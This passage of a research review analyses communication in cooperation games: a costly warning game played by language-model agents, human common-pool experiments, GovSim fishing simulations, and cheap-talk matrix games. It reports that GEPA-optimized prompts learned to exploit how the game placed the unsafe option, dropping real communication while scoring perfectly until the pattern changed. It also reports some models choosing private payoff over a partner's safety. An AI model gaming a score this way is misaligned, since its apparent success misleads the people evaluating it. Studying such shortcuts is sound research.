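Here $\bar L$ is the share of agents that took the easy question and got it right, $\bar F$ is the share that made the correct final choice, and $\bar Q$ is the share that queried. $T$ is 1 if every agent chose correctly and 0 otherwise. The fee $k$ is normally 0.10. In larger groups the agents form a ring, and each can query only the next agent's case.

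The main difficulty is that an agent must pay for a fact before it has anything to say. Lying is less of a problem, because once the agent has paid, passing the fact on truthfully costs nothing and helps to earn the team reward.

Suppose that an agent chooses correctly only if it receives a warning, and that the two agents share the team reward equally. Their payoffs with the normal fee are then:

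| | Agent 2 queries | Agent 2 answers the easy question |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 queries** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Agent 1 answers the easy question** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a Stag Hunt. An agent that queries gains 0.05 if its partner also queries and loses 0.45 otherwise, so querying is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 90% likely to query. The agents can't settle this by talking, because the board opens only after they have decided. The all-or-nothing team reward has the same effect as Holmstrom's outsider. If one agent lapses, everyone loses the prize, so each agent has a reason not to lapse.

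A higher fee removes that reason. With a fee of 0.20, two agents that both query get 0.45 each. Either could get 0.50 by leaving the querying to its partner, but if both do this, they get 0.35 each. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, as they do for any fee between 0.15 and 0.30. Above 0.30, the pair does better if neither agent queries.

### A test with scripted partners

To measure how models respond to the private cost alone, Malenfant replaced the other agent with a script. The script ensured that the team succeeded if and only if the tested model queried, and that the model's own final choice was correct whether or not it queried. The prompt told the model to consider its private payoff. Malenfant varied the fee and the model's share $\alpha$ of the team reward.

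With two agents, the whole team reward is worth 2 × 0.50 = 1 point, so a model with share $\alpha$ gets $\alpha$ points from it. Querying is worth $0.15+\alpha-k$ to the model, and the easy question is worth $0.35+0.15=0.50$. The two are equal when

$$\alpha = 0.35 + k .$$

With the normal fee, a model should therefore query only if its share is above 0.45. At a share of 0.40, it would get 0.45 for querying and 0.50 for the easy question. Querying would still bring the group a full point for a fee of 0.45, so this is a simple example of Holmstrom's problem.

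Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which they queried:

| Model | Share 0.05 below the boundary | At the boundary | Share 0.05 above it | All decisions in which querying did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 46.3 |
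| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 70.2 |
| Fable 5 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra followed their private interest almost perfectly. The share at which they switched differed from the predicted one by an average of 0.013 and 0.024, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the boundary, with an average error of 0.030, but this low error overstates how consistently it followed its self-interest, because it often went back to querying further below the boundary, where querying lowered its payoff more.

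Muse Spark and Fable 5 queried more than half the time at every combination of fee and share. Both correctly answered every question about which action had the higher payoff, so they had not misread the payoffs. In one of its stated reasons, Fable 5 declined to trade the other agent's safety for "a tiny private gain". The prompts describe an unsafe option that another agent is about to choose, and models trained to avoid harm might respond differently to the same payoffs with neutral labels.

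### The full game

With a scripted partner, a model has only one decision to make. In the full game, it also has to write the warning, use the one it receives and rely on a partner that might do neither. The next table gives results for pairs of the same model with the normal weights and fee:

| Model | Agents that queried | Agents that got a correct warning and chose correctly | Games in which both chose correctly |
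|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44.4% | 44.4% | 20.0% |
| Fable 5 | 26.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 hardly ever refused to query for a scripted partner, but in the full game it usually took the easy question. This may be because not querying was certain to cause harm in the scripted test, whereas a query in the full game might achieve nothing. Either test alone would have been misleading about how cooperative the model is.

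GPT-5.6 Sol had acted selfishly with scripted partners, but here its behaviour followed the pair's interest more closely than the individual agent's. At a fee of 0.20, it queried 77.8% of the time, even though each agent would do better by leaving the querying to its partner. The rate was 70.0% at a fee of 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40.

Larger groups make the Stag Hunt riskier. With ten agents, an agent gains from querying only if each of the other nine is at least about 98.8% likely to query. Opus 4.8 queried 90.0% of the time in pairs but only 14.7% of the time in groups of ten, which never succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol still queried 96.0% of the time in groups of ten, and those groups succeeded in 68.9% of games. Almost all of its failures came from each agent's small chance of not querying, since ten agents who each query 96% of the time independently will all query in only 66.5% of games.

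Some smaller models failed at a later stage. OLMo-7B, for example, would look cooperative judged by its 76.9% query rate alone, but only 11.2% of its agents received a correct warning and then chose correctly.

### How better prompts made talking unnecessary

Malenfant next tried to improve the models' play with GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions without changing the model. The model plays a batch of games, reviews its own reasoning and scores, and proposes new instructions. GEPA keeps the instructions that score better. The feedback never identified the unsafe option.

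Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100% while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents had almost stopped exchanging information, yet both chose correctly every time.

They could do this because of how Malenfant generated the cases. The unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value, as it is in both cases of the example above. No single game gives this away, but a model that reviews many scored games can discover it. In three separate runs, Muse Spark wrote itself the same rule: avoid the highest-valued option and take the next one. (Part of the improvement was more mundane. Before optimization, only 44.4% of its agents gave every answer in the required format, and afterwards all of them did.)

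To check that the prompts depended on this pattern, Malenfant froze them and changed how the game placed the unsafe option. In one version its position had no relation to the visible values, and in the other it was always the lowest-valued option. Querying still revealed the truth in both. The table gives team success:

| Instructions | Highest value unsafe | No relation | Lowest value unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
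| Muse Spark, original | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| Muse Spark, all three optimized prompts | 100.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.8, two of its optimized prompts | 100.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.8, its third optimized prompt | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

When the lowest-valued option was unsafe, the correct choice was the highest-valued one. Muse Spark's agents kept avoiding it and took the second-best option, so their choices were always safe but never correct. The unoptimized model did well in both new versions, usually by querying, so these versions were not too hard.

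Two of Opus 4.8's prompts used the same shortcut, while the third told the agents to query every time. All three reached 100% team success in new games with the original pattern, so team success alone did not distinguish them. Nemotron-3 Ultra's three prompts split the same way. Among smaller open models, OLMo3.1-32B improved by querying more, and Qwen3.6-27B improved without querying.

GEPA did what Malenfant had asked it to do, because the shortcut scores higher in the game than querying and warning. Agents that use the shortcut answer the easy question, choose correctly and pay no fee, which earns 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00, while agents that query and warn each other earn 0.55.

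### Cases that differ only in the hidden fact

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, is a prompt-optimization method that rewards agents for obtaining and sharing information when it helps. It creates four versions of the game from one set of visible values. For each agent, the unsafe option is either the highest-valued or the second-highest. Agents see the same information before querying in all four versions, so a fixed rule based on the values must fail in at least one.

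The method then replays each game with and without the query, and scores a prompt by its worst result across the four versions. It improves three sets of instructions one at a time, for querying, for writing warnings and for using warnings, and then tests them together. GEPA still proposes the new wording.

Malenfant ran this three times for each of five models and tested the results on all three patterns from the earlier experiment:

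| Model | Agents that queried | Success, highest value unsafe | Success, no relation | Success, lowest value unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 99% | 42.2% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4B | 92% | 26.0% | 40.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 29.2% | 52.6% | 66.1% |

The two large models now communicated in every game. The small models queried often but still made mistakes afterwards. OLMo-7B passed on the right fact about 99% of the time, but its agents often chose wrongly even after a correct warning.

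It is less clear which part of CREDIT is responsible for its results. The method includes a bonus for queries that improve the score in all four versions, but Opus 4.8 never earned it in the games used to select its prompts. If one agent skips its query, the score falls from 0.55 to 0.20 when the partner guesses wrongly but rises to 0.775 when the partner guesses correctly, so querying can't improve the score in every version. Each Opus 4.8 run accepted just one revision, to the instructions for the first stage, where the method compares the worst outcome with a query to the worst outcome without one. The results seem to come from the matched cases and that comparison.

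CREDIT also makes agents give up some of their score for information they may not need. When the lowest-valued option was unsafe, none of Opus 4.8's queries improved the score, because its agents would have chosen correctly without them. Constant querying guarantees 0.55 whatever the pattern, whereas the shortcut earns 1.00 while the pattern lasts and 0.35 once it reverses.

### Whether the game ever required communication

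The best silent score has to allow for agents that know how the game generates its cases. It is easy to calculate here. The table gives the average score per agent with the normal weights and fee, assuming that the two cases are independent:

| Position of the unsafe option | Best score without messages | Score if both agents query and warn |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest value | 1.00 | 0.55 |
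| Any of the four, equally likely | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Always the lowest value | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Either of the two highest, equally likely | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the second row, for instance, silent agents pick the highest-valued option. Each is right three-quarters of the time and both are right 9/16 of the time, for a score of 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.5625 ≈ 0.74. When only one agent queries, the score is no higher than the silent score in any row.

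So the gain from talking is zero in every version, including the matched cases that CREDIT uses. Removing the pattern is not enough to make communication necessary under the rules, because each agent loses 0.45 in fees and missed reward by communicating, and the information has to be worth more than that. A designer could use the last row's rule for placing the unsafe option and raise the weight on team success from 0.50 to 1.00. Silent agents would then score at most 0.675 and communicating agents 1.05.

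Removing the message board from untrained models would have suggested the opposite conclusion, that the game requires communication. When a fee of 0.40 led GPT-5.6 Sol to stop querying, its agents picked the unsafe option 95.6% of the time and the team never succeeded. Removing the board would probably have a similar effect. These agents did need warnings, but only because they had not yet learned the pattern. A model can therefore need communication in an environment before training but not after.

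Trust-and-Split is safer in this respect because its best silent score already assumes players who know exactly how the game deals the hands. More experience can't raise that score. HiddenBench has a weakness closer to Malenfant's. Its shared facts always point to a wrong answer, so an agent could learn to distrust them.

When an environment is too complicated for such a calculation, researchers can change the hidden pattern after training, as Malenfant did. If success then collapses, that is good evidence that the agents were relying on a shortcut. Even if success holds steady, the agents may not be communicating. For example, when the lowest-valued option was unsafe, the unoptimized Opus 4.8 succeeded in every game but queried only 0.3% of the time.

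## Human groups sharing a resource, with and without discussion

In experiments, groups of people who share a resource in silence usually overuse it, and most manage it much better once they can discuss it. This contradicts standard theory, which predicts that non-binding discussion won't help selfish players when nobody has private information. In that case, a silent group can in principle score as well as one that talks.

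### An investment game

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner ran the best-known of these experiments. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, asked whether groups can keep agreements that no outside authority enforces. Eight people each receive 10 or 25 tokens per round and divide them between a safe account and a shared pool. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a teaching page on these experiments, gives the payoffs for a version by Eva Ebenhöh. A token in the safe account pays 5 cents. If the group puts $X$ tokens into the pool, the pool pays out

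$$23X-0.25X^2$$

cents, which the players divide in proportion to what each put in. Each token in the pool therefore earns $23-0.25X$ cents, and every extra token lowers the return on all the others.

A player who puts $x$ tokens into a pool that then holds $X$ tokens in total earns $x(18-0.25X)$ cents more than by keeping them safe. With the other players' investments fixed, this surplus is largest when $x + X = 72$, so if all eight players are selfish, each invests 8 tokens and the pool holds 64. The group does best with 36 tokens in the pool, earning a total surplus of 324 cents. At 64 tokens the total surplus is 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

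Players can do better than this without talking. If everyone silently puts in 4 tokens, the group earns 320 cents, 99% of the maximum. A plan in which four particular players put in 4 and the other four put in 5 reaches the optimum of 36 tokens exactly. Talking therefore doesn't raise the highest total the group can earn, so any benefit from discussion shows that players need it in practice even though the rules don't make it necessary.

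### What the groups did

Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarises the results. In the main discussion experiments, groups played ten rounds in silence and then met face to face before each later round. They returned to their terminals to invest anonymously, and afterwards learned only the group's total investment. In other experiments, players could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents, and these groups could see what each player had invested. The table gives the share of the maximum surplus that groups earned, before subtracting any fees and fines:

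| What groups could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but invest | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | close to 100% | 62% |
| Fine each other, without talking | not tested | 39% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | not tested | 85% |
| Talk once and adopt their own system of fines | not tested | 93% |

Fines alone raised the surplus, but their cost wiped out the gain. Players sometimes fined people who had invested little, apparently in revenge for fines they suspected those people had imposed. Groups that talked once before they could fine each other still had 69% after costs. Players also departed from theory by paying to punish. Theory predicts that nobody will, since the punisher bears the whole cost and everyone shares the benefit.

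The 93% comes from four groups of experienced players who agreed on both an investment level and a scale of fines. Two other groups had the same opportunity but adopted no such agreement, and they averaged 56%. Their players invested too much 42% of the time, compared with 4% in the groups with fines. Because each group chose whether to adopt an agreement, the four that did may have been more cooperative to begin with.

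A single discussion without fines helps less than repeated discussions. EconPort reports that a single discussion raised the yield, but the yield dropped again after a couple of rounds.

The effect of talking looks larger as a percentage of the surplus than as a percentage of collective welfare, which also includes the safe 5 cents per token. With 25 tokens each and the payoffs above, a rise from −3% to 62% of the surplus increases the group's total by 21%, from about 990 cents per round to 1,201. Estimates of the surplus earned also vary. For the same research programme, Schmitt, Swope and Walker, in *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*, report 34% without talking and 99% with it for 10 tokens, and 21% and 73% for 25 tokens. The two summaries probably average different sets of groups or rounds, but talking has a large effect in both.

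### Why silent groups did worse than selfish ones

With 25 tokens, silent groups earned less than the 40% that perfectly selfish players would have earned. Their investments rose until the pool's return collapsed, fell until the return recovered, and then rose again. Many players said afterwards that they invested more when the pool had paid over 5 cents per token in the previous round, and less when it had paid under 5 cents.

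Players who follow that rule tend to invest more than the selfish prediction of 64 tokens, because the pool pays more than 5 cents per token until it holds 72. At 72 tokens, the pool's whole benefit is gone. Mistakes also lead to larger losses when players have more tokens. If all eight players invest everything, they lose 160 cents with 10 tokens each and 6,400 cents with 25. In 1997, Peter Deadman programmed artificial agents with similar rules of thumb, and they reproduced both the rise and fall of investments and the gap between the 10-token and 25-token versions.

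The larger endowment also gives players more reason to break an agreement. Suppose the other seven players keep to an average of 4.5 tokens. A player with 10 tokens gains about 36 cents by investing them all, which costs the group as a whole 8 cents. A player with 25 tokens can gain 62 cents by investing 20, which costs the group 60 cents. In Ostrom's account, players who could talk broke their agreements 5% of the time with 10 tokens and 13% of the time with 25.

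Players could not tell who was investing too much, but they complained anyway. One said that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Such complaints often brought the culprit back to the agreed level, even though an anonymous player faced no penalty for ignoring them.

### When some users are not in the room

Discussion works less well when it leaves out some of the people who use the resource. Schmitt and colleagues let six of the eight players talk, while the two outsiders invested independently. In one version, random draws determined the outsiders' investments, and in two others the outsiders were people in a separate room.

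Under the payoffs above, two outsiders can get nearly all the benefit of an agreement among the six insiders. If the insiders agree to invest an average of 4.5 tokens each, the outsiders' best response is to invest 15 each. Each insider then earns a surplus of 17 cents, hardly more than the 16 cents everyone earns when all eight are selfish, while each outsider earns 56 cents.

Schmitt and colleagues found that outsiders responded to the insiders' restraint. Insiders also broke agreements more often when they could blame the outsiders for a high total. Because groups anticipated these problems, they had trouble reaching an agreement at all.

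### Harvesting a resource in real time

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010), groups of five harvested a shared resource in real time, as fishers and foresters do, rather than making one simultaneous decision per round. Each participant moved a figure around a 29 × 29 grid on a screen, collecting tokens worth 2 cents each. Each four-minute period began with 210 tokens, and new ones grew as they harvested, at a rate that depended on how many were left nearby.

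A group that harvests as fast as it can collects only slightly more than the initial 210 tokens. The best strategy yields about 665 by keeping half of the cells full for most of the period and harvesting everything just before the end. Only a quarter of the cells are full at the start, so the group has to wait before it begins harvesting.

The researchers divided 33 groups among six treatments. Each group played three periods in silence and three with an added option, and the order varied by treatment. The option was a text chat before each period, costly punishment, or both. To punish another participant, a player gave up one token to take two from them.

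Groups that started in silence emptied the grid within about 90 seconds, and they did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first. A regression across all the groups gives the following estimates, against a baseline of 298 tokens per period:

| Feature of the game | Estimated effect on tokens collected |
|---|---|
| Discussion before the current period | +92 |
| Punishment available in the current period | +4 (not statistically significant) |
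| Discussion in the first three periods | +121 |
| Punishment available in the first three periods | −32 |

Discussion helped more with each period in which groups could use it. Adding punishment to discussion brought no significant further gain. When groups that could not talk received the power to punish, their earnings fell.

The likely reason is that a punishment is hard to interpret when nobody can explain it. A participant who loses two tokens may have harvested too fast, in the wrong place or too much. Punished participants slowed down when the group could talk, but behaved no differently from anyone else when it could not. Fines alone did raise the surplus before costs in the investment game, where players made just one choice per round and the offence was easier to identify. However, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) found that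 in another game with a nonlinear payoff, discussion helped but punishment did not, whether or not players could communicate.

Groups that had talked for three periods did not earn significantly less after the researchers stopped them from talking. Groups that had been able to both talk and punish did earn less after losing both options. The drop occurred in groups that had actually used punishment, so Janssen and colleagues suggest that punishing erodes agreements. But these groups may have punished because their agreements were already failing.

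### The evidence across many experiments

These games belong to a much larger literature. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of experiments on prisoners' dilemmas and found that pure self-interest usually failed to predict what people did. It even predicted the wrong direction for the effect of monetary stakes.

Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009) combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation. On average, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation ($d = 1.01$). If cooperation follows a bell curve in both conditions, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84% of those who could not.

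The effect was stronger for face-to-face discussion than for written messages, and in larger groups than in smaller ones. Written messages can still work, as the chat in the harvesting game shows, but less reliably. Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, describes a version of the investment game with a chat room in which groups still converged on the outcome predicted for selfish players.

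### Why discussion helps people

Janssen, Lee and Tyson list several explanations for the effect of discussion, and all of them may be true at once. Discussion may create a group identity, help people understand the game, show them who is likely to cooperate, let them make commitments to each other, or establish norms.

Better understanding of the game can account for part of the improvement in the investment game. Silent groups with 25 tokens earned −3% of the surplus and could have gained up to 43 percentage points by pursuing their own interests more competently. Groups that talked earned 62%, and the last 22 points required restraint. With 10 tokens, silent groups already earned close to what was predicted for selfish players, so nearly all of the improvement with talking required restraint.

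Agreeing on a plan probably matters more in the harvesting game. Groups that chatted often agreed to collect nothing for a set time so that the tokens could grow back. One person who waits alone just leaves more for the others, and someone who has never seen the grid half full may not realise that waiting increases the harvest. Participants would still know this after the chat closed, which may be why the benefits of chatting lasted. They could also see each other's figures on the screen and tell whether anyone was breaking the agreement. In the investment game, the benefit of a single discussion faded, perhaps because people understood the agreement but could not see who was keeping it, and so needed to renew their promises.

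Promises and group identity are harder to separate because, as *Encouraging Cooperation* (2008) points out, people who discuss a dilemma can make promises about it and also come to feel like a group. One way to separate them is to have people discuss an unrelated topic, so that they get to know each other without making promises about the game. Robyn Dawes, Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee tried this in 1977. Discussing an unrelated topic did little to increase cooperation, while discussing the dilemma increased it a great deal, so acquaintance alone can't be the main explanation.

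John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Dawes later found that promises were associated with more cooperation only in groups where every member had promised. This fits the idea that people cooperate as long as they expect everyone else to do the same. But universal promising could also be a sign that a group already feels united. In a post titled *Science paper*, Janssen wrote that talk had a strong and lasting effect in the harvesting experiment but that the precise reason was uncertain.

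## Language models sharing a resource: GovSim with the discussion removed

GovSim is a simulation in which five language models share a resource, much as people did in the experiments above. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it and concluded that communication is critical for cooperation. The paper's results only partly support this. When agents couldn't talk, they took more than a sustainable share more often, but their resource did not run out significantly sooner and they did not earn significantly less.

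### The lake

In the main version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, five agents running on the same model privately decide how many tons to catch. A moderator then announces every catch, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months. Each agent's prompt includes the rules and an instruction to maximise its own income over many months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the lake with a pasture or a polluted river.

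A full lake recovers completely if at least 50 tons remain after fishing, so the group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Over 12 months that makes 120 tons per agent, which Piatti and colleagues treat as the maximum. (Emptying the lake in the last month would add 10 more, but the prompt doesn't say which month is last.)

Suppose one agent catches 20 tons in the first month while the others catch 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. To let the lake refill, the group can catch only 30 tons in the second month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 26 tons instead of 20, the others get 16 each, and the group gets 90 instead of 100. If all five agents try to catch 12 tons a month, just 2 more than the sustainable amount, they empty the lake in the third month, having caught 32 tons each.

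The greedy agent gains in this example only because the others cut back to repair the damage. If they keep catching 10 tons each, the stock can never rise above 80 again, and the greedy agent can get at most 40 more tons however long the game lasts. So it is in an agent's interest to hold back if the others do too and the game has long to run. But if the others are about to empty the lake, an agent gains nothing by holding back. In this respect GovSim resembles a Stag Hunt more than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

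No agent has private information about the lake. Each knows its capacity, how fast the fish reproduce and how many agents there are, so each can work out alone that its share is 10 tons. Under GovSim's rules, a group can therefore reach the highest total without talking, though agents can still need to talk in practice to reach it.

### What happened without discussion

Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four models that had sustained the resource for all 12 months in more than 10% of runs. Most of the other models exhausted it in the first month. Discussion could hardly have prevented this, because the first discussion comes after the first harvest, as Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*.

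The headline result is that agents overused the resource 22% more without discussion. "Over-usage" here means the percentage of individual catches that exceed the sustainable level. Averaged over the four models and three versions, it rose from about 24% to 45%, so the 22% is a difference in percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 21%.)

The next table shows how many months the resource lasted on average:

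| Model | Lake, talking | Lake, silent | Pasture, talking | Pasture, silent | River, talking | River, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The resource lasted longer with discussion in five of the twelve comparisons and longer without it in another five. Overall, the resource lasted about a month less without discussion and agents earned 4 tons less each, but neither difference was statistically significant. Discussion may have helped a lot in some cases, such as GPT-4o in the river scenario, but the average for each case comes from only about five runs.

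Overuse can rise without harming the group if other agents catch less than their share. Without discussion, GPT-4o agents exceeded the limit in 31.67% of their catches, yet the fish stock lasted all 12 months in every run. With discussion, they almost never exceeded the limit, but they averaged only 71 of the possible 120 tons because they fished too little.

The overuse figures also look inconsistent. A run that lasts one month contains five catches, so the percentage that are too large must be a multiple of 20. Claude 3 Haiku's agents, who could talk, emptied the lake in the first month of every run, but Piatti and colleagues report over-usage of 35.71% each time, which is 5 out of 14. When GPT-4o-mini did the same in the reproduction, Curvo and colleagues recorded 100%. The figures for runs without discussion fit the definition. For example, GPT-4o's 31.67% is 95 of the 300 catches in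 five full runs.

The totals for talking groups may have included messages as well as catches. If so, overuse would look rarer whenever agents talked, and the 22 points would overstate the effect of discussion. But this could not account for the whole difference, because GPT-4o's over-usage of the lake was 0.35% with discussion, about one-ninetieth of the figure without it.

### What the agents talked about

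Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to classify the messages. According to the body of the paper, 54% were negotiation, 45% information and 1% about relations between agents, such as excuses or punishment. The introduction gives 62% for negotiation, which is also the average of the detailed results in the appendix. A researcher who checked 100 messages agreed with GPT-4-turbo's more detailed labels 72% of the time.

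In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one, but they could easily set it too low. In one example, they had caught 49 tons between them, just under the sustainable limit of 50, but one agent worried that they were "cutting it close" and another proposed a limit of 40. That would leave 60 tons, enough to grow to 120, but the lake holds only 100, so the group would give up 10 tons a month and gain nothing.

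### Calculation or trust

Discussion could help agents by giving them reason to trust each other, or by prompting one of them to work out the sustainable catch. To see what models do on their own, Piatti and colleagues gave them the rules and a stock between 10 and 100 tons, and asked how much they would catch. The best models chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time, averaged over the three versions. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer in the full game ($R^2=0.92$).

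Piatti and colleagues take this as further evidence that communication is what leads agents to sustainable norms. But many models that chose badly could calculate the sustainable limit when asked to. Claude 3 Opus correctly stated the largest sustainable catch from the lake in 98% of problems that told it to assume equal catches, but chose a sustainable catch in only 35% when simply asked how much it would take. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 100% and 4%. These models either didn't think of the calculation unprompted or didn't act on it.

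Agents did much better when given a one-line hint that the stock would shrink next month if everyone caught more than a stated number of tons, which is 10 when the lake is full. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. On average, the hint added 4 months of survival and 29 tons to each agent's catch. Claude 3 Haiku's lake lasted all 12 months instead of one, and GPT-4o's catch rose from 71 to 117 tons.

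The hint contains no promise from anyone and no statement that the other agents have received it too, so it gives agents little new reason to trust one another. This suggests that the agents' failure to calculate was a large part of the problem. However, the wording about what "everyone" does may also cue a social norm, so the hint doesn't test calculation alone. The agents could also still talk, so the experiment does not show how much the hint would help a silent group.

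Trust and persuasion probably matter more when an agent has different aims from the others. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined, told to make money and not care whether any fish remained. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%. In one conversation, a newcomer who had just caught 40 tons gave way when the others objected, and offered to discuss a sustainable plan. Piatti and colleagues did not run this experiment without discussion, so it is unclear whether seeing the stock shrink would have had the same effect.

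### Newer models

Curvo and colleagues reran the lake version with three runs per model and found that the same models succeeded and failed as before. They also tested newer models. DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish stock in every run without the hint, and its agents caught 119.4 of the possible 120 tons each without ever exceeding the limit, so they must have caught nearly 10 tons each in the first month, before anyone had spoken. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake immediately without the hint, but its agents caught the full 120 tons each with the hint.

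Mixed groups give some evidence of persuasion. With one GPT-4o-mini agent and four running DeepSeek-V3, the GPT-4o-mini agent caught too much in the first month but cut back after the discussion, and the lake lasted in all runs. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two running DeepSeek-V3, the lake was empty before the first discussion. Wording also mattered when Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house from which agents had to remove trash, a task they describe as mathematically equivalent. GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models that had failed with the lake lasted all 12 months in this version.

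The most direct recent evidence on silent groups comes from Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, who removed both the discussion and the hint. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, with its extended reasoning switched off, and played 50 games of each version. They varied only the steps that the prompt asked agents to go through before choosing a catch:

| Instructions to silent agents | Lake: share of the 12 months survived | Lake: group's total catch | All versions: share survived | All versions: total catch |
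|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the situation and take the most useful action | 46.5% | 226 | 26.5% | 155 |
| Predict what the others will do and respond | 63.3% | 357 | 32.2% | 207 |
| Work out how the group should divide the task | 99.0% | 550 | 85.2% | 400 |

With the last set of instructions, silent agents caught nearly the sustainable maximum of 600 tons from the lake, matching the 544 tons that GPT-4-turbo groups caught with discussion in 2024. The instructions don't mention fish or state a safe catch. They require the agent to decide whether each target needs several agents at once, must be divided into shares or must be handled in stages, and then to take its own part. An agent that follows them adopts a norm of sharing in addition to doing arithmetic.

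Yuan and colleagues examined what agents asked for in the first month of the pasture version and found two kinds of mistake. Agents that reasoned freely often worked out how much the group could take while letting the pasture recover, but forgot to divide that amount by the number of agents. Each then asked for 50 units, and two such agents are enough to exhaust the pasture. Agents that predicted the others' behaviour expected them to take a lot and tried to take theirs first. Discussion might correct both the miscalculation and the lack of trust.

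Even the best instructions sometimes failed. In longer games, the agents harvested sustainably until one month they divided the whole stock among themselves instead of half of it. One such mistake ends the game, even for a group that usually reasons well. A discussion before the harvest might catch the error, but in GovSim the discussion comes afterwards.

Two other 2026 studies kept the discussion in every condition. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents how they regarded each other. Groups of three did clearly better with friendly, trusting or receptive relations than with the opposite relations in 10 of 12 comparisons across four models. Agents' behavior evidently depends on their expectations of one another as well as on calculation. Compared with saying nothing about relations, however, positive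 relations improved some models' results and worsened others'.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent needs 7 tons a month to survive. The lake can provide 10 tons per agent, more than enough for everyone, but groups that could only talk got through all 12 months without anyone starving in just 52.5% of runs. The figure was 75% when groups could also vote on binding laws, although the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

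None of these studies runs a 2026 model both with and without discussion, so the benefit of discussion for newer models is still unmeasured. In the lake version, agents can manage without it if they work out their share and keep to it. Silent groups of GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o agents did this well enough in 2024 to keep the fish stock from collapsing. Yuan and colleagues' silent agents did so less reliably with the pasture and the river, where they survived 72.0% and 84.5% of the months, respectively. Extended reasoning might improve survival there without any messages, but Yuan and colleagues left it switched off.

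## Adding a message channel to the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and public goods games

GovSim tests arithmetic, timing and trust at once, so it is hard to tell which of them discussion improves. Games with a small payoff table are easier to analyse because the table determines what a message could change. When researchers add message channels to such games, the same language model can keep every promise in one game and break nearly all of them in another.

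### What the payoffs allow a message to do

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, use four two-player games that differ only in the order of their payoffs. Each agent chooses A (cooperate) or B, and its own points are as follows:

| Game | Both choose A | A against B | B against A | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
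| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

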